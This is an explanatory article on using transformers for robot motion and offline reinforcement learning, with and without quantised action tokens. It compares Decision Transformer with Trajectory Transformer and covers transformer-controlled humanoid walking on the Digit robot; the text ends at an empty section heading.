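# Transformers for robot motion and reinforcement learning, with and without quantised tokens

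## How a transformer takes in and puts out continuous values

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most language models now use it. These models write text by picking one entry after another from a vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word fragments. The vocabulary had about 37,000 entries in the 2017 paper's English–German system. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) reports about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

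A robot arm's controller takes joint angles, velocities or torques, which are continuous values. To move the arm with a transformer, an engineer can divide each value's range into a finite number of intervals and represent each interval with a symbol, so that motion resembles text, or can pass the real numbers through the network as they are.

The transformer architecture does not require discrete symbols, which enter only where a designer puts them, at the input or the output. Many researchers nevertheless thought quantisation was more or less compulsory. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui et al., 2022) says that transformers are designed for discrete tokens and not for continuous values, although its own model takes continuous observations as input. *GIVT* (Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer, 2023) reports a similar consensus among people who build image generators, then presents a transformer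 that generates images without any quantisation.

### From symbols to vectors and back

In a text model, a tokeniser first turns the text into a list of integers, each the number of a vocabulary entry. An embedding table then supplies one vector per integer, a row of 512 real numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the place in the sequence. From here on it handles only vectors. In each layer, learned matrices turn the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value, which attention combines as

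$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, and the next layer repeats these steps. After the last layer, an output matrix $W$ turns the final vector $z$ into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax gives the probabilities of the next entry, $p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wz)$.

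So the integers appear only at the two ends. (The softmax inside attention computes weights for an average. It does not force a choice among symbols.)

Even the embedding table is a matrix multiplication in disguise: looking up row 5 is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a one in fifth place and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in the arithmetic demands a vector of that special kind. Take a vector $x$ of seven joint angles and a learned matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ with seven rows and 512 columns, and compute

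$$h = xW_{\mathrm{in}} + b.$$

The result has the same shape as a word's embedding, so every later layer works unchanged. Image classifiers already took in patches of pixels this way. Tschannen and colleagues did the same in a generator, replacing the lookup table with a single linear layer.

A linear layer maps nearly equal angles to nearly equal vectors from the start, whereas a table gives every symbol its own unrelated vector, so the model has to learn from data that symbols 127 and 128 are neighbours. But a table can attach any vector to any part of the range, which one linear layer cannot do.

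### Two meanings of "token"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "token", which is used in two ways. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) defines a token as an element of the vocabulary, identified by an integer, and treats its position in the sequence as a separate input. But people also call whatever occupies a position a token, whether or not it came from a vocabulary. For example, Tschannen and colleagues use "soft tokens" for real-valued vectors that take the place of symbols in the sequence.

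Suppose a robot reports seven joint angles at each instant. A designer can put all seven in one sequence position as a real-valued vector, or spread them over seven positions, each holding one of 256 symbols. Both designs feed "tokens" to a transformer, but only the second quantises the angles. It is safest to use "token" for a position in the sequence and to state separately whether that position holds a discrete symbol or a vector of real numbers.

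### Terms from control and reinforcement learning

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) writes a robot policy as

$$\pi_\theta : (o_{t-k:t},\, g_t) \to a_{t:t+H-1},$$

a map from recent observations $o$ and an instruction or subgoal $g$ to the next $H$ actions. When $H$ is greater than one, the output is an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions predicted together. A robot need not carry out the whole chunk: *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes the common practice of executing only the first few steps and then computing a fresh one.

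A *trajectory* is the record of one run, or episode: the situations, actions and, where they exist, rewards, in order. The *return* is the total reward along it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define the return from time $t$ onwards as

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the length of the episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most one, makes later rewards count for less.

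Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high return, usually by trial and error. *Offline reinforcement learning* looks for such a policy using only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. *Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to copy demonstrated actions instead of seeking a high return. Its data are pairs of observations and actions and, as *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) points out, contain no reward information.

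*Autoregression* means generating a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The formula holds equally for words and for real-valued vectors.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Behaviour cloning needs a loss, a number that measures how far the policy's output lies from the demonstration and that training then reduces. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that navigate among people, gives the two standard ones. For continuous actions the usual choice is squared error,

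$$L_{\mathrm{SE}}=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\,\lVert \pi(o)-a\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the predicted action, $a$ the demonstrated one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. For discrete actions it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated symbol:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid o)\right].$$

The two losses are related. Shafiullah and colleagues note that a log-probability loss reduces to squared error if one assumes that the actions follow a single bell curve of fixed width around the prediction. Cross-entropy over symbols assumes no shape for the distribution, but it ignores the distance between symbols. If the policy gives the correct symbol a probability of 10%, the loss is $-\ln 0.1\approx 2.3$, whether the other 90% is on the neighbouring symbol or at the far end of the range.

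### What quantisation costs in precision

To use cross-entropy on a real number, a designer first has to quantise it. The general recipe, which *Less Is More* (2025) gives for time series, keeps a finite codebook of vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ and replaces each data vector $v$ by the index of its nearest entry:

$$z=\arg\min_k \lVert v-e_k\rVert^2.$$

The simplest form of quantisation divides the range of one coordinate into equal bins. If a gripper's sideways position spans 10 cm, each of 256 bins is $100/256\approx0.39$ mm wide. The error is at most half a bin, just under 0.2 mm, when the decoder returns the middle of the bin. If all three spatial coordinates are divided this way and each has its maximum error, the gripper misses by $\sqrt{3}\times0.195\approx0.34$ mm.

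The error grows with the range. With 256 bins, a coordinate that spans a metre has bins 3.9 mm wide and errors of up to 2 mm. Narrowing the bins to 0.39 mm takes 2,560 of them. Giving every complete action its own symbol is impractical, because seven coordinates with 256 bins each make $256^7$ combinations, about $7\times10^{16}$. Practical schemes therefore use several symbols for one action, or learn a small codebook of typical actions. Shafiullah and colleagues used a codebook, and their policy also outputs a continuous offset, which it adds to the centre of the chosen bin to recover the lost detail.

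### Left or right of an obstacle

If quantisation only lost precision, nobody would bother with it. Its main attraction shows when the same observation has several good answers.

Suppose that demonstrators steer round an obstacle, half of them on the left (action $-1$) and half on the right (action $+1$). A policy that must output one number $c$ has the expected squared error

$$\tfrac12(c+1)^2+\tfrac12(c-1)^2=c^2+1,$$

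which is smallest at $c=0$, straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations do not help, since the best prediction under squared error is always the mean of the actions. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the remaining loss into the variation within each way of acting and the variation between them. Here the variation within is zero, and the whole remaining loss of 1 comes from the gap between left and right. Absolute error, the other common regression loss, behaves a little differently. Its best prediction is the median, so a 70–30 split in favour of the left gives $-1$, where squared error gives $-0.4$. At exactly half and half, every value from $-1$ to $+1$ does equally well, zero included.

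If the range is divided into bins and the policy is trained with cross-entropy, the best output puts probability ½ on the bin at $-1$ and ½ on the bin at $+1$. A sample from this distribution goes left or right. The benefit depends on sampling or taking the most likely bin, because averaging the distribution would return zero again. If the policy predicts two steps at once and samples them independently, half of its plans begin on one side and continue on the other. Autoregression avoids this by conditioning the second step on the sampled first one.

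In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) reproduced this example in the laboratory. They recorded 100 demonstrations of pushing an object past an obstacle to a target, half on each side, and tested each trained controller in 20 trials on a real arm. Cloning with squared error failed every trial, pushing the object forward into the obstacle. Two other methods succeeded in 95% and 90% of trials, and neither relied on a softmax over bins. The first chose, from candidate actions in the training data, the one it predicted would bring the scene closest to the goal. The second was an offline reinforcement learning method, which learned from rewards how good each action was.

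In simulation, Shafiullah and colleagues had an arm push two blocks into two squares in any order. A squared-error network never got a block into a square in 1,000 attempts, while their transformer with binned actions placed at least one in 96% of attempts and both in 71%. Some of that gap may be due to the architecture, because the squared-error network was a plain feed-forward network. On a simulated driving task whose data contained two routes, the two models each reached the goal in 98% of runs. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that a finite network may settle on one of the demonstrated options and forget the other, so squared error does not always lead to a collision.

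How much the type of output matters depends on how often a task offers more than one sensible action. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested steering policies on real roads, with three runs per model past three side roads. The regression model swerved towards the side road in 89% of these passes and a classifier over discrete steering values in 44%, a difference of about four swerves in nine passes. A mixture density network, which predicts a continuous distribution with several peaks, had the lowest rate, 33%. The classifier did not reduce how often the safety driver had to intervene over the whole route, most of which had only one sensible steering angle.

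### Distributions without bins

The averaging in the left-or-right example comes from predicting a single number. As the last result shows, a policy that predicts a distribution avoids it, even if the distribution is continuous.

*Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reduced the requirement to a loss that measures how well the predicted distribution fits the data and a procedure for drawing samples from that distribution. Softmax over a vocabulary provides both with very little computation, which largely explains its popularity. Tschannen and colleagues instead used a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. For vectors of $d$ numbers and $k$ curves, the network outputs $kd$ means, $kd$ variances and $k$ weights, and training minimises the negative log-probability as before. Two narrow curves at $-1$ and $+1$, each with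 weight ½, solve the obstacle problem without bins. On a standard image benchmark where lower scores are better, their model scored 4.64 and its quantised counterpart scored 4.92.

A mixture has a preset number of curves, which limits the shapes it can take. Li and colleagues replaced it with diffusion, which turns random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps. The transformer outputs a vector $z$ for each position, and a small extra network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise $\varepsilon$ in a corrupted value $x_t$:

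$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t\mid t,z)\rVert^2.$$

This loss is also a squared error, but it does not make the robot steer into the obstacle. The network averages only over the noise that could have produced the corrupted value it is given. A value that has already drifted towards $+1$ almost certainly came from $+1$, so each step moves it further to that side. Robot researchers had already used diffusion for actions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Flow matching, a closely related method, also moves noise step by step towards a plausible action.

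Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a smooth map from noise to continuous actions can give substantial probability to many well-separated options only if it changes very sharply between neighbouring noise values or sends some of the noise into the gaps between options, where no demonstrator acted. A softmax over bins has neither problem, since it can put half its probability at each end of the range and almost none in the middle.

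## Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer: the same tasks without and with quantisation

In June 2021 two groups at the University of California, Berkeley, applied GPT-style transformers to the same simulated robots. In this design, taken from language models, each position in the sequence can attend only to earlier ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, fed the robots' measurements to the network as real numbers. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, sorted every measurement into bins and called their model Trajectory Transformer. Both groups hoped to replace most of the usual components of reinforcement learning with sequence prediction.

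Comparing the two papers is a poor test of quantisation because the models differ in many other ways, but it shows what modelling with and without it involves.

### The shared tasks

The data came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its main locomotion tasks use three simulated robots that move in a vertical plane: HalfCheetah, which runs on two legs; Hopper, which hops on one; and Walker2d, which walks on two. Each robot has three datasets. "Medium" holds a million steps from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. "Medium-replay" holds everything an agent recorded while training to that level, including early failures. "Medium-expert" combines the medium data with a million steps from an expert. Scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and the averages below cover all nine datasets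 unless stated otherwise.

### Decision Transformer: real numbers in and out

Chen and colleagues represent each time step as three items, in the order $\hat R_t$, $s_t$, $a_t$, and join the steps into one sequence. Here $s_t$ is the robot's state, $a_t$ is its action, and $\hat R_t$ is the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted return from step $t$ onwards. The return-to-go is easy to compute in training because the recording contains the whole episode.

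Each return-to-go, state and action takes up one position. Separate learned linear layers for the three kinds of input turn them into vectors of 128 numbers, so all 17 numbers of HalfCheetah's state share one position. The model adds a learned vector for the time step, and the transformer then processes the last 20 steps, up to 60 positions. The output at the position of $s_t$ can depend on $\hat R_t$, $s_t$ and all earlier inputs, but not on $a_t$. A final linear layer turns this output into the predicted action, which for HalfCheetah is six real numbers, and training minimises the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions. The model does not quantise any of these numbers. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, and found that this did not help.

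So far, the method is behaviour cloning with an extra input. This input matters at test time, when the future rewards are unknown and the user supplies a target return instead. For HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues set a target of 6,000. The model receives this target and the starting state, and outputs an action. The simulator carries out the action and gives back a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the first step earns 5, the next return-to-go is 5,995. The loop repeats until the episode ends, with one pass through the network per action and no value function or search. On the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the robot's returns matched the requested ones almost exactly over a wide range.

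Squared error, which fails in the left-or-right example, did not seriously harm Decision Transformer's performance here, probably because the input leaves little doubt about which action follows. The recordings come from one policy, from two, or from successive stages of one policy's training, and the return-to-go and recent history give a good indication of which policy or stage was acting. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why history helps on Atari video games, where cutting it to a single step reduced the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9.

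### The 2021 scores and a mismatch in the data

Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. The paper reports an average of 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning, but the nine scores it lists average 47.7. The reported figure seems to have been swapped with the one that includes a fourth task, Reacher. Conservative Q-learning was the strongest competitor, with 63.9. It learns a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. It lowers the estimate for actions that the data do not contain, so that the policy does not choose them because their returns are overestimated.

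Decision Transformer's lead of almost 11 points over conservative Q-learning comes from comparing scores on different versions of the D4RL data. Chen and colleagues copied conservative Q-learning's scores from its original paper, which used version 0, but ran their own model on version 2. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) point out the mismatch. For version 2, Janner and colleagues list conservative Q-learning at 77.6, slightly ahead of Decision Transformer. Three of the nine datasets account for nearly all of the change in conservative Q-learning's score between versions; on Hopper's medium-replay data, it rises from 48.6 to 95.0. The claim that Decision Transformer matches established methods on these tasks was therefore about right.

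Chen and colleagues also asked whether their model did anything more than copy the best part of the data. They ran behaviour cloning on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps, ranked by the return of the episode. On the medium and medium-replay data, Reacher included, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7. Decision Transformer's eight scores average 54.9, although the paper prints 56.1. Chen and colleagues argued that choosing the best percentage requires trials in the environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid, and that filtering wastes data when there is little of it. On Atari games, where they used 1% of the available recordings, cloning the top 10% scored 28.5 on Breakout, while Decision Transformer scored 267.5.

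### Trajectory Transformer: a bin for every number

Janner and colleagues gave every number its own position in the sequence, including each coordinate of the state and of the action. Each position holds one of 100 symbols. With $N$ state coordinates and $M$ action coordinates, one time step reads

$$s_t^1,\dots,s_t^N,\;a_t^1,\dots,a_t^M,\;r_t,\;R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is again a return-to-go, this time discounted. The model learns by cross-entropy to predict each symbol from all those before it. It therefore predicts what the robot will do, how its body will respond and what reward will follow, which makes it a policy and a simulator in one. Because each coordinate is conditioned on the previous ones, the model can represent dependencies between joints without assuming any particular shape for the distribution.

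Trajectory Transformer was tested with two ways of placing the bins. Uniform bins divide the range of a coordinate into 100 equal intervals. Quantile bins each contain 1% of the training data, so they are narrow where data are dense. Suppose a joint's velocity ranges from −20 to 20 but 90% of the readings lie between −2 and 2. Uniform bins are 0.4 wide, so ten of them cover the range from −2 to 2, compared with ninety quantile bins.

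The quantile version averaged 78.9 and the uniform version 72.6. Almost all of this gap comes from HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where quantile bins scored 95.0 and uniform bins 40.8. Without that dataset, the averages are 76.9 and 76.6, and each scheme scores higher on four of the remaining eight datasets. Janner and colleagues attribute the exception to the large range of velocities in that dataset, which leaves uniform bins too coarse to reproduce the expert's precise movements. This comparison is the most informative about quantisation in the two papers, because only the edges of the bins change.

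To choose an action, the model plans with *beam search*, a method from machine translation that repeatedly extends a set of partial sequences and keeps only the most promising ones. Translation programs rank sequences by probability, but Janner and colleagues rank them by the predicted reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go, which estimates the reward after the plan ends. Within each time step, they still draw symbols according to the model's probabilities, which keeps the plans close to behaviour in the data. Their standard settings keep 256 candidate plans and look 15 steps ahead. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and then the search starts again.

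The predicted return-to-go guides planning poorly when reward comes only at a distant goal. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze, Janner and colleagues replaced it with a Q-function from implicit Q-learning, a method that learns values without evaluating actions outside the data. Trajectory Transformer with this Q-function averaged 84.0 over five datasets, against 63.2 for implicit Q-learning alone. Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 and scored zero on four of the five, which contain few complete runs to the goal.

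### Twenty-five positions per step, or three

HalfCheetah has 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates. With the reward and the return-to-go, one time step takes

$$17+6+1+1=25$$

positions in Trajectory Transformer and 3 in Decision Transformer. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so covering the same stretch of time takes about $(25/3)^2\approx 69$ times as many. Janner and colleagues kept the history short: five steps, which already fill 125 positions, while Decision Transformer sees twenty steps in 60.

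To plan 15 steps in HalfCheetah, Trajectory Transformer must generate $15\times25=375$ symbols one after another. With 256 candidate plans, it generates 96,000 symbols before the robot moves once, whereas Decision Transformer computes its action in a single pass. Janner and colleagues report that choosing an action could take several seconds, which is too slow for real-time control of most systems, though a smaller search often worked just as well.

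The problem gets worse for robots with more joints. In *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how decision time grows with the number of coordinates. They assumed a real robot needs 20 decisions per second and found Trajectory Transformer far too slow for that. On tasks with a simulated hand that has 24 action coordinates, Trajectory Transformer had an average score of 20.1, below plain behaviour cloning at 36.7 and conservative Q-learning at 40.3.

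Their own planner also searches over discrete symbols, but it met the speed requirement and averaged 51.9. A transformer encoder reads each time step as one real-valued vector and summarises three steps at a time, and the model replaces each summary with the nearest of 512 learned codebook entries. A 15-step plan therefore takes five symbols instead of 375. A decoder trained with squared error turns the symbols back into real-valued states and actions. Trajectory Transformer was slow because it used a separate symbol for every number and then searched over all of them, and coarser quantisation removed most of that slowness.

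### Why the scores do not isolate quantisation

Decision Transformer's 74.7 lies between Trajectory Transformer's 72.6 with uniform bins and 78.9 with quantile bins, so even the direction of the difference depends on which version one picks. The two models also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Decision Transformer | Trajectory Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a position | a return-to-go, a whole state or a whole action, as real numbers | one coordinate, as one of 100 symbols |
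| What the model predicts | actions | states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go |
| Training loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| How it picks an action | one pass, given a target return | beam search, 15 steps ahead |
| History in view | 20 steps | 5 steps |
| Network | 3 layers, 1 attention head each | 4 layers, 4 attention heads each |

Any of these could produce a gap of four points. The search is a strong candidate. Janner (2023) wrote in his dissertation, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, that sequence models of this kind are accurate but limited by the search algorithms used with them. Neither group ran a clean test that changed only the representation, for example by giving Decision Transformer a softmax over bins for each action coordinate.

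Janner and colleagues found one sign that bins help with prediction. Their model predicted 100 steps of a simulated humanoid's movement, and the result looked the same as a real recording. A standard set of feed-forward networks lost accuracy after a few dozen steps. The transformer stayed about as accurate when it could see only one step back, so Janner and colleagues credit the architecture and the coordinate-by-coordinate bins rather than the long memory. But the feed-forward networks described the next state with a bell curve. A more flexible continuous output, such as a mixture or diffusion, might have done as well as the bins, and the experiment did not include one.

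The gap between the two scores is also small compared with the noise. Chen and colleagues trained with three random seeds, which *Q-learning Decision Transformer* describes as often too few to compare methods. Jiang and colleagues list scores for twelve version-2 datasets, the usual nine plus three for the four-legged Ant. Decision Transformer averages 81.5, Trajectory Transformer 82.2, conservative Q-learning 83.2 and implicit Q-learning 84.1. These results support the conclusion that a transformer can reach this level without quantisation, and that a hundred bins per coordinate also suffice if their edges suit the data.

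### Decision Transformer against other methods since 2021

Later researchers largely ignored bins and examined the broader claim that predicting actions from a desired return can replace reinforcement learning. They found that whether this holds depends on the rewards and on who produced the data.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran the methods themselves on the nine datasets. With the normal rewards, given at every step, conservative Q-learning averaged 83.6 and Decision Transformer 77.5. They then moved each episode's total reward to its last step, without changing the states or actions. Conservative Q-learning fell to 40.8, while Decision Transformer fell only to 76.6. Q-learning updates its estimate for one step from its estimate for the next, so the effect of a reward at the end has to pass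 back through every step of the episode, whereas Decision Transformer receives the total directly as input.

On two simulated arm tasks with machine-generated data and reward only at the end, Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of trials, behaviour cloning in 57% and conservative Q-learning in 30%. Behaviour cloning did best when people provided the demonstrations. It reached 91% on data from a single skilled operator, compared with 83% for Decision Transformer and 46% for conservative Q-learning, and it stayed ahead on all seven datasets from operators of mixed skill. Decision Transformer needed roughly the top 20% of the recordings to reach its best score, while conservative Q-learning needed about 5%. Conservative Q-learning held up better when strong random disturbances were combined with poor data.

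Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that delayed reward, which had seemed to favour Decision Transformer, is a weak reason to use it. If all the reward comes at the end, the return-to-go has the same value at every step, so it only labels the whole trajectory as good or bad. One could instead discard the bad trajectories and clone the rest. They did this with a small feed-forward network, keeping the top 10% of trajectories on all nine datasets. Its average score was 78.2, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. The simpler method scored higher on seven datasets, had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time. On the two arm tasks it succeeded in 89% of trials and Decision Transformer in 86%.

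These margins are small, and two of the seven wins are by less than 1.5 points on medium-expert data, where both methods score above 100. The results are also uneven. On Hopper, filtering gained 22 points with the medium-replay data but lost 12 with the medium data. Still, a fixed cut-off of 10% worked without tuning for each dataset, which weakens Chen and colleagues' 2021 objection to filtering. In Decision Transformer's favour, it does seem to learn something from poor trajectories, since its average fell to 72.9 when Omori and colleagues trained it on only the filtered locomotion data.

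Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a similar dependence on rewards with the four-legged Ant. When reward came at every step, Decision Transformer averaged 97 over four datasets, conservative Q-learning 105 and implicit Q-learning 111. They then replaced the rewards with a single mark for each trajectory, 1 for the top quarter and 0 for the rest. With these marks, Decision Transformer averaged 99, conservative Q-learning 97 and implicit Q-learning 83. On the medium-expert data, Decision Transformer did much better with the single mark (120.6) than with rewards at every step (90.2). This result fits the view that Decision Transformer works largely by sorting good trajectories from bad, though it comes from one dataset with four seeds.

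Newer variants have improved the scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that two successive returns-to-go differ only by a reward the robot has already received, so past returns-to-go add nothing about the future. Their version removes them from the sequence, leaving two positions per step, and uses the current return-to-go to rescale and shift the transformer's output just before the action layer. The average score over the nine datasets rises from 75.0 to 82.6, with nearly half of the gain coming from Hopper's medium data. Merely hiding the old returns-to-go from attention brought almost no improvement. The gain came from changing how a single real number enters the network, which is unrelated to the use of bins.

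Other variants bring back the value functions that Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. For example, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) trains a Q-function on the recorded data, then uses it to align the requested return with the model's behaviour. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists return-conditioned prediction as one branch of offline reinforcement learning, alongside value-based methods. Both kinds of method are limited by what the data contain.

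Published comparisons still need checking because they can mix scores from different versions of the data. The results table of Wang and colleagues labels every dataset as version 2, but its conservative Q-learning column repeats the nine version 0 scores that Chen and colleagues had copied in 2021.

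## Humanoid walking with continuous inputs and outputs

Decision Transformer worked without quantised values in simulation. A physical robot is a harder test because its sensors are noisy, its motors respond late and a fall can break it. Two studies from the University of California, Berkeley, used transformers to control a walking humanoid without quantising the sensor readings or motor commands. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science Robotics* in 2024) trained its controller by trial and error in simulation. *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar network to predict recorded motion, much as a language model predicts text.

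Both groups used Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics that is about 1.6 m tall and weighs 45 kg. Neither controller used a camera.

### From joint readings to joint targets

The first controller runs fifty times a second. At each step, it combines joint readings, data from a motion sensor in the robot's body, the operator's desired walking velocity and the previous action into one real-valued vector. A small feed-forward network converts this vector into 192 numbers, which take up one position in the transformer's input sequence. The transformer processes the last 16 positions, or 0.32 seconds of history, and another small network turns the result into the next action. The whole model has only 1.4 million parameters.

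An action consists of target angles for 16 joints and stiffness settings for eight joints in the legs. A simple controller at each joint then computes the torque

$$\tau = k_p(q^*-q)-k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle, $\dot q$ the joint's velocity, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are the settings, known as gains. This works like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target. It runs 1,000 times a second, so it keeps correcting the joint between the transformer's outputs.

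The transformer produces all the numbers of an action in one pass. If it generated a separate symbol for each number, one after another, as Trajectory Transformer does, it would have to produce at least $24\times50=1{,}200$ symbols a second.

### Training in simulation

Transformers were considered hard to train with reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) found that the standard design often did no better than acting at random. They made training stable, including on a task with continuous actions, by moving the normalisation steps and adding learned gates.

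Radosavovic and colleagues found that learning directly from the sensor history was slow, so they trained in two stages. First, a feed-forward "teacher" learned to walk with access to the simulator's full state, including quantities that the real robot cannot measure. The transformer, or "student", then learned from the sensor history alone, with the loss

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}).$$

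The first term rewards good walking. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks to zero about halfway through training, so the student can eventually outperform the teacher. Training with both terms worked better than training with either alone.

The researchers trained the policy in thousands of simulated environments at once. These varied in friction, body mass, sensor noise, delays and other properties, and had flat, rough or gently sloping ground. Such variation is meant to make the real robot resemble another simulated variant. Before moving to the hardware, the researchers checked the policy in Agility's more accurate simulator without further training.

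### Policy gradients without a vocabulary

Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms used here, work by trying actions and making the successful ones more probable, so the policy must assign probabilities to actions. It can do this with either a softmax over bins or a bell curve over continuous values.

*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same architecture, describes the usual arrangement for continuous actions. The network outputs the mean $\mu_i$ of a Gaussian for each number in the action, and training also learns the spread $\sigma_i$ of each Gaussian. During training, the program samples actions from these Gaussians, which lets the robot explore. On the real robot, it uses the mean.

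Any exact real number has probability zero under a Gaussian, but its probability density is enough. For one coordinate $a$ of the action and a history $h$,

$$\log\pi(a\mid h)=-\frac{(a-\mu(h))^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma+\text{constant}.$$

The basic policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the *advantage* $\hat A$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. A second network, the critic, helps to estimate this during training. The derivative of the log-density with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. A sampled action that does better than average therefore pulls the mean towards itself, and one that does worse pushes it away.

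For example, suppose that the mean target for a hip is 0.30 radians, the spread is 0.05, and the program tries 0.35. If the robot then walks better than expected, training raises the mean. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in both reinforcement learning studies, limits how far such an update can go. It compares the action's density under the new and old policies and, with the follow-up's settings, removes the incentive to raise this ratio above 1.2. Moving the mean from 0.30 to 0.31 gives a ratio of

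$$\exp\left(\frac{0.05^2-0.04^2}{2\times0.05^2}\right)\approx1.20,$$

so this one sample supports a shift of about a hundredth of a radian. (For a complete action, the ratio is the product over all coordinates.)

A single bell curve cannot represent both ways round the obstacle in the left-or-right example, but this matters less in reinforcement learning, because the policy only needs to find one action that works, rather than reproduce a mixture of demonstrations. If the mean starts slightly to the left of centre, collisions and successes will tend to push it further left. However, a policy with a narrow spread may never sample a better action far from its current mean.

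### What the history contains

A single observation is not enough to determine whether the robot is on a slope, carrying a load or standing on something slippery. The history helps because it contains both the commanded joint angles and the angles the joints then reached. A leg that lags further behind its target than usual may be carrying extra weight or pushing against something. Radosavovic and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses such differences to adapt as the robot walks, without any change to its parameters.

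On a course that went from flat ground to a downward slope and back, the robot took small steps on the slope and then resumed its normal gait. The transformer's internal vectors formed separate groups for the flat and sloping sections. This is weak evidence that the network represents terrain itself, since the robot also moved differently in each section. The effect of history length is more convincing, because controllers with longer histories performed better on both slopes in a simulated test.

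The robot also recovered when its foot caught on a step, although it had encountered none in training. It lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts.

### The outdoor tests

Radosavovic and colleagues tested the controller for a week on plazas, pavements, running tracks and grass without a safety frame, and the robot did not fall. In the laboratory, it stayed upright when people threw a large ball at it, pushed it with a stick or pulled it from behind. It also walked over cables and bubble wrap, and carried several kinds of bag. It followed the requested speed imperfectly, moved sideways better to the left than to the right, and could still fall after a very strong pull.

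Simulations compared the transformer with Agility's own controller, using ten runs on each terrain. Both handled slopes well, but the transformer did better on steps and loose planks. It also outperformed a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network trained in the same way. None of these comparisons changed how actions were represented, so they support the choice of a transformer but don't show whether dividing actions into bins would have worked better or worse.

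### Walking as next-token prediction

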